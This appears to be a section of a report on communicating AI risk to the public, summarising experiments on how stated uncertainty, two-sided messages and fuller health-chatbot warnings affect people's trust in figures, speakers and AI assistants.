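These experiments were about present facts, while warnings about AI are mostly about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) also tested a forecast in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They first told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, and gave some of them a range of 10% to 34%. They then gave 2,309 people in Britain either an estimate of current deaths or a forecast for the following week.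 The table shows how each way of expressing uncertainty changed trust, in standard deviations, compared with giving the figure alone.

| Experiments | Trust in the figure, with a range | Trust in the figure, with a vague sentence | Trust in the source, with a range | Trust in the source, with a vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments combined | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.03 (may be zero) | −0.21 |
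| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.19 | −0.04 (may be zero) | −0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, Britain | +0.07 (may be zero) | −0.25 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

In the British experiment, people trusted the forecast about as much as the estimate of current deaths, and uncertainty had much the same effect on trust in both. The results also held outside surveys. The BBC's news website randomly showed its readers one of three versions of an article on unemployment. The 1,531 readers who answered questions about it trusted the figure and the statisticians as much when the article gave a range as when it didn't.

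Suppose the head of an AI company says there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a disaster. Adding "but it could be anywhere from 5% to 35%" would probably lower trust in the figure a little and trust in the speaker hardly at all. Adding "but nobody really knows" would probably lower trust more. Saying "roughly 20%" would make little difference, because people who read a figure with "estimated" or "around" thought it was as certain as people who read the figure alone did.

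This comparison calls for caution for two reasons. First, researchers got the 17% by studying patients, but there are no past disasters caused by superintelligent AI to count, so many listeners may think the executive made up the 20%, and a range wouldn't reassure them. Second, the experiments used official reports and government statisticians, who had no obvious financial interest in the figures. Someone who suspects an executive of seeking publicity might see the range as an excuse to mention its frightening end.

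One result suggests that distrust may not much affect how people react to stated uncertainty. In the fourth experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted migration figures and the civil servants behind them less than other people did, but a statement of uncertainty changed trust by about the same amount in both groups. People who distrust AI companies might likewise start with less trust but react to a range in the same way as anyone else.

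A range also gives listeners information that a single percentage leaves out. If the executive thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, the overall chance of disaster is still 20% (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 35%). But the range shows that research could change the estimate a great deal, which is a reason to do the research before building the system. If the decision can't be postponed, the range makes no difference to it.

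Openness about uncertainty did not raise trust in any of these experiments, so a company shouldn't expect to gain trust from it. The loss of trust in the figure isn't necessarily bad, because people who learn that an estimate is rough have good reason to rely on it less.

### Stating and answering objections

A two-sided message mentions the case against its own conclusion. Daniel O'Keefe's *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999) pooled decades of experiments and found that messages were slightly more persuasive when they stated an objection and answered it than when they ignored it. They were slightly less persuasive when they left the stated objection unanswered, except in advertising, where this did no clear harm. Martin Eisend's meta-analysis *Two-Sided Advertising* (2006) found that advertisers seemed more credible when they admitted a drawback of their product.

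These findings fit the experiment on GM food, in which a plain list of objections and replies improved attitudes more than a statement that scientists agree. They also suggest that a company that mentions the charge that its warning is a sales pitch should also answer it. A good answer would contain something outsiders can check, such as the results of an independent test, because listeners who doubt the company's sincerity may not accept its word.

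The August script in the dial tests was the more promising kind of two-sided message. It admitted that the danger sounds like Hollywood and then described a real event. The admission may have had a drawback, since Engagious thinks it could be one reason participants talked so much about films. It is probably better to leave out an objection that listeners haven't thought of, but most people already know that killer machines appear in films.

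The size of these effects for AI companies is unknown because most speakers in the pooled experiments weren't warning about their own products. Greg Kestin put objections to Nate Soares at Harvard, but there was no comparison group that heard the talk without them.

### Warnings that lower trust in a product

AI companies also warn users about everyday use, usually with a line such as "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared that line with much fuller warnings about using language models for health information.

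The researchers recruited 500 American adults through Prolific. Before using a simulated chatbot, 384 read a series of cards. Each card named a risk, explained it and showed a conversation in which the AI gave a poor answer about health. Some cards covered risks of AI in general and others covered its use in health, and half of the versions also explained how language models work. The other 116 saw only the usual one-line warning. Everyone then looked at the same five conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness, and rated their trust in AI assistants for health information.

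Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among people who had read the cards and 3.13 among those who hadn't (*d* = −0.45). Cards about health lowered trust more than cards about AI in general. The explanations of how language models work had no clear effect.

Lower trust can be the right result, because a product warning should lead people to trust the product as much as it deserves. Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of questions about medicines correctly. A user who thinks it is right 95% of the time may take a wrong dose without checking, and a warning that lowers her estimate to 80% protects her. But if the warning lowers another user's estimate from 80% to 60%, he may ignore good advice. A drop in average trust could come from either kind of user.

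Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that the warnings corrected excessive trust. Among people who saw only the usual line, those who knew least about language models trusted them most. The cards lowered trust most among people with little knowledge, bringing their trust closer to that of better-informed people. However, the knowledge test had only two questions, and the researchers didn't measure whether people became better at telling good answers from bad ones. Participants who read the cards were no more confident than the others about when to use AI (3.85 against 3.97 out of 5). Many wrote that they should verify important information, but few said how.

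The effect also depended on the task. The cards made people less inclined to prefer AI to a web search for medical questions and for help living with a disability or illness, but not for emotional companionship. The examples were not equally credible to everyone. One participant objected that the AI on the cards was substantially worse than any they had used. Another thought a card about privacy meant that AI can retrieve a real person's medical records. Users can compare a warning about a chatbot with their own experience, which they can't do with the attack on Hugging Face, so an unrepresentative chatbot example may backfire more easily.

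Some of the effect may have come from the procedure. People who read the cards also had to rate how important each risk was and write down their thoughts, which the other participants did not do. The cards therefore got far more attention than a warning on a real website would. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid for part of the research, and one of the researchers, Munmun De Choudhury, discloses that she sits on an OpenAI expert council on well-being.

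The experiment measured trust in the product, not in whoever gives the warning. The questions were about "AI assistants like ChatGPT or similar tools", and even the one on good intentions was about whether the assistants care about the user's well-being, not whether OpenAI does. If OpenAI put the same cards into ChatGPT, users might rely less on its medical answers and think better of the company for being frank. They might also wonder why OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT for medical advice at all. Either reaction is compatible with a *d* of −0.45. A company that judged its warnings by how much people trust the chatbot afterwards would have a reason to keep the vaguest one.
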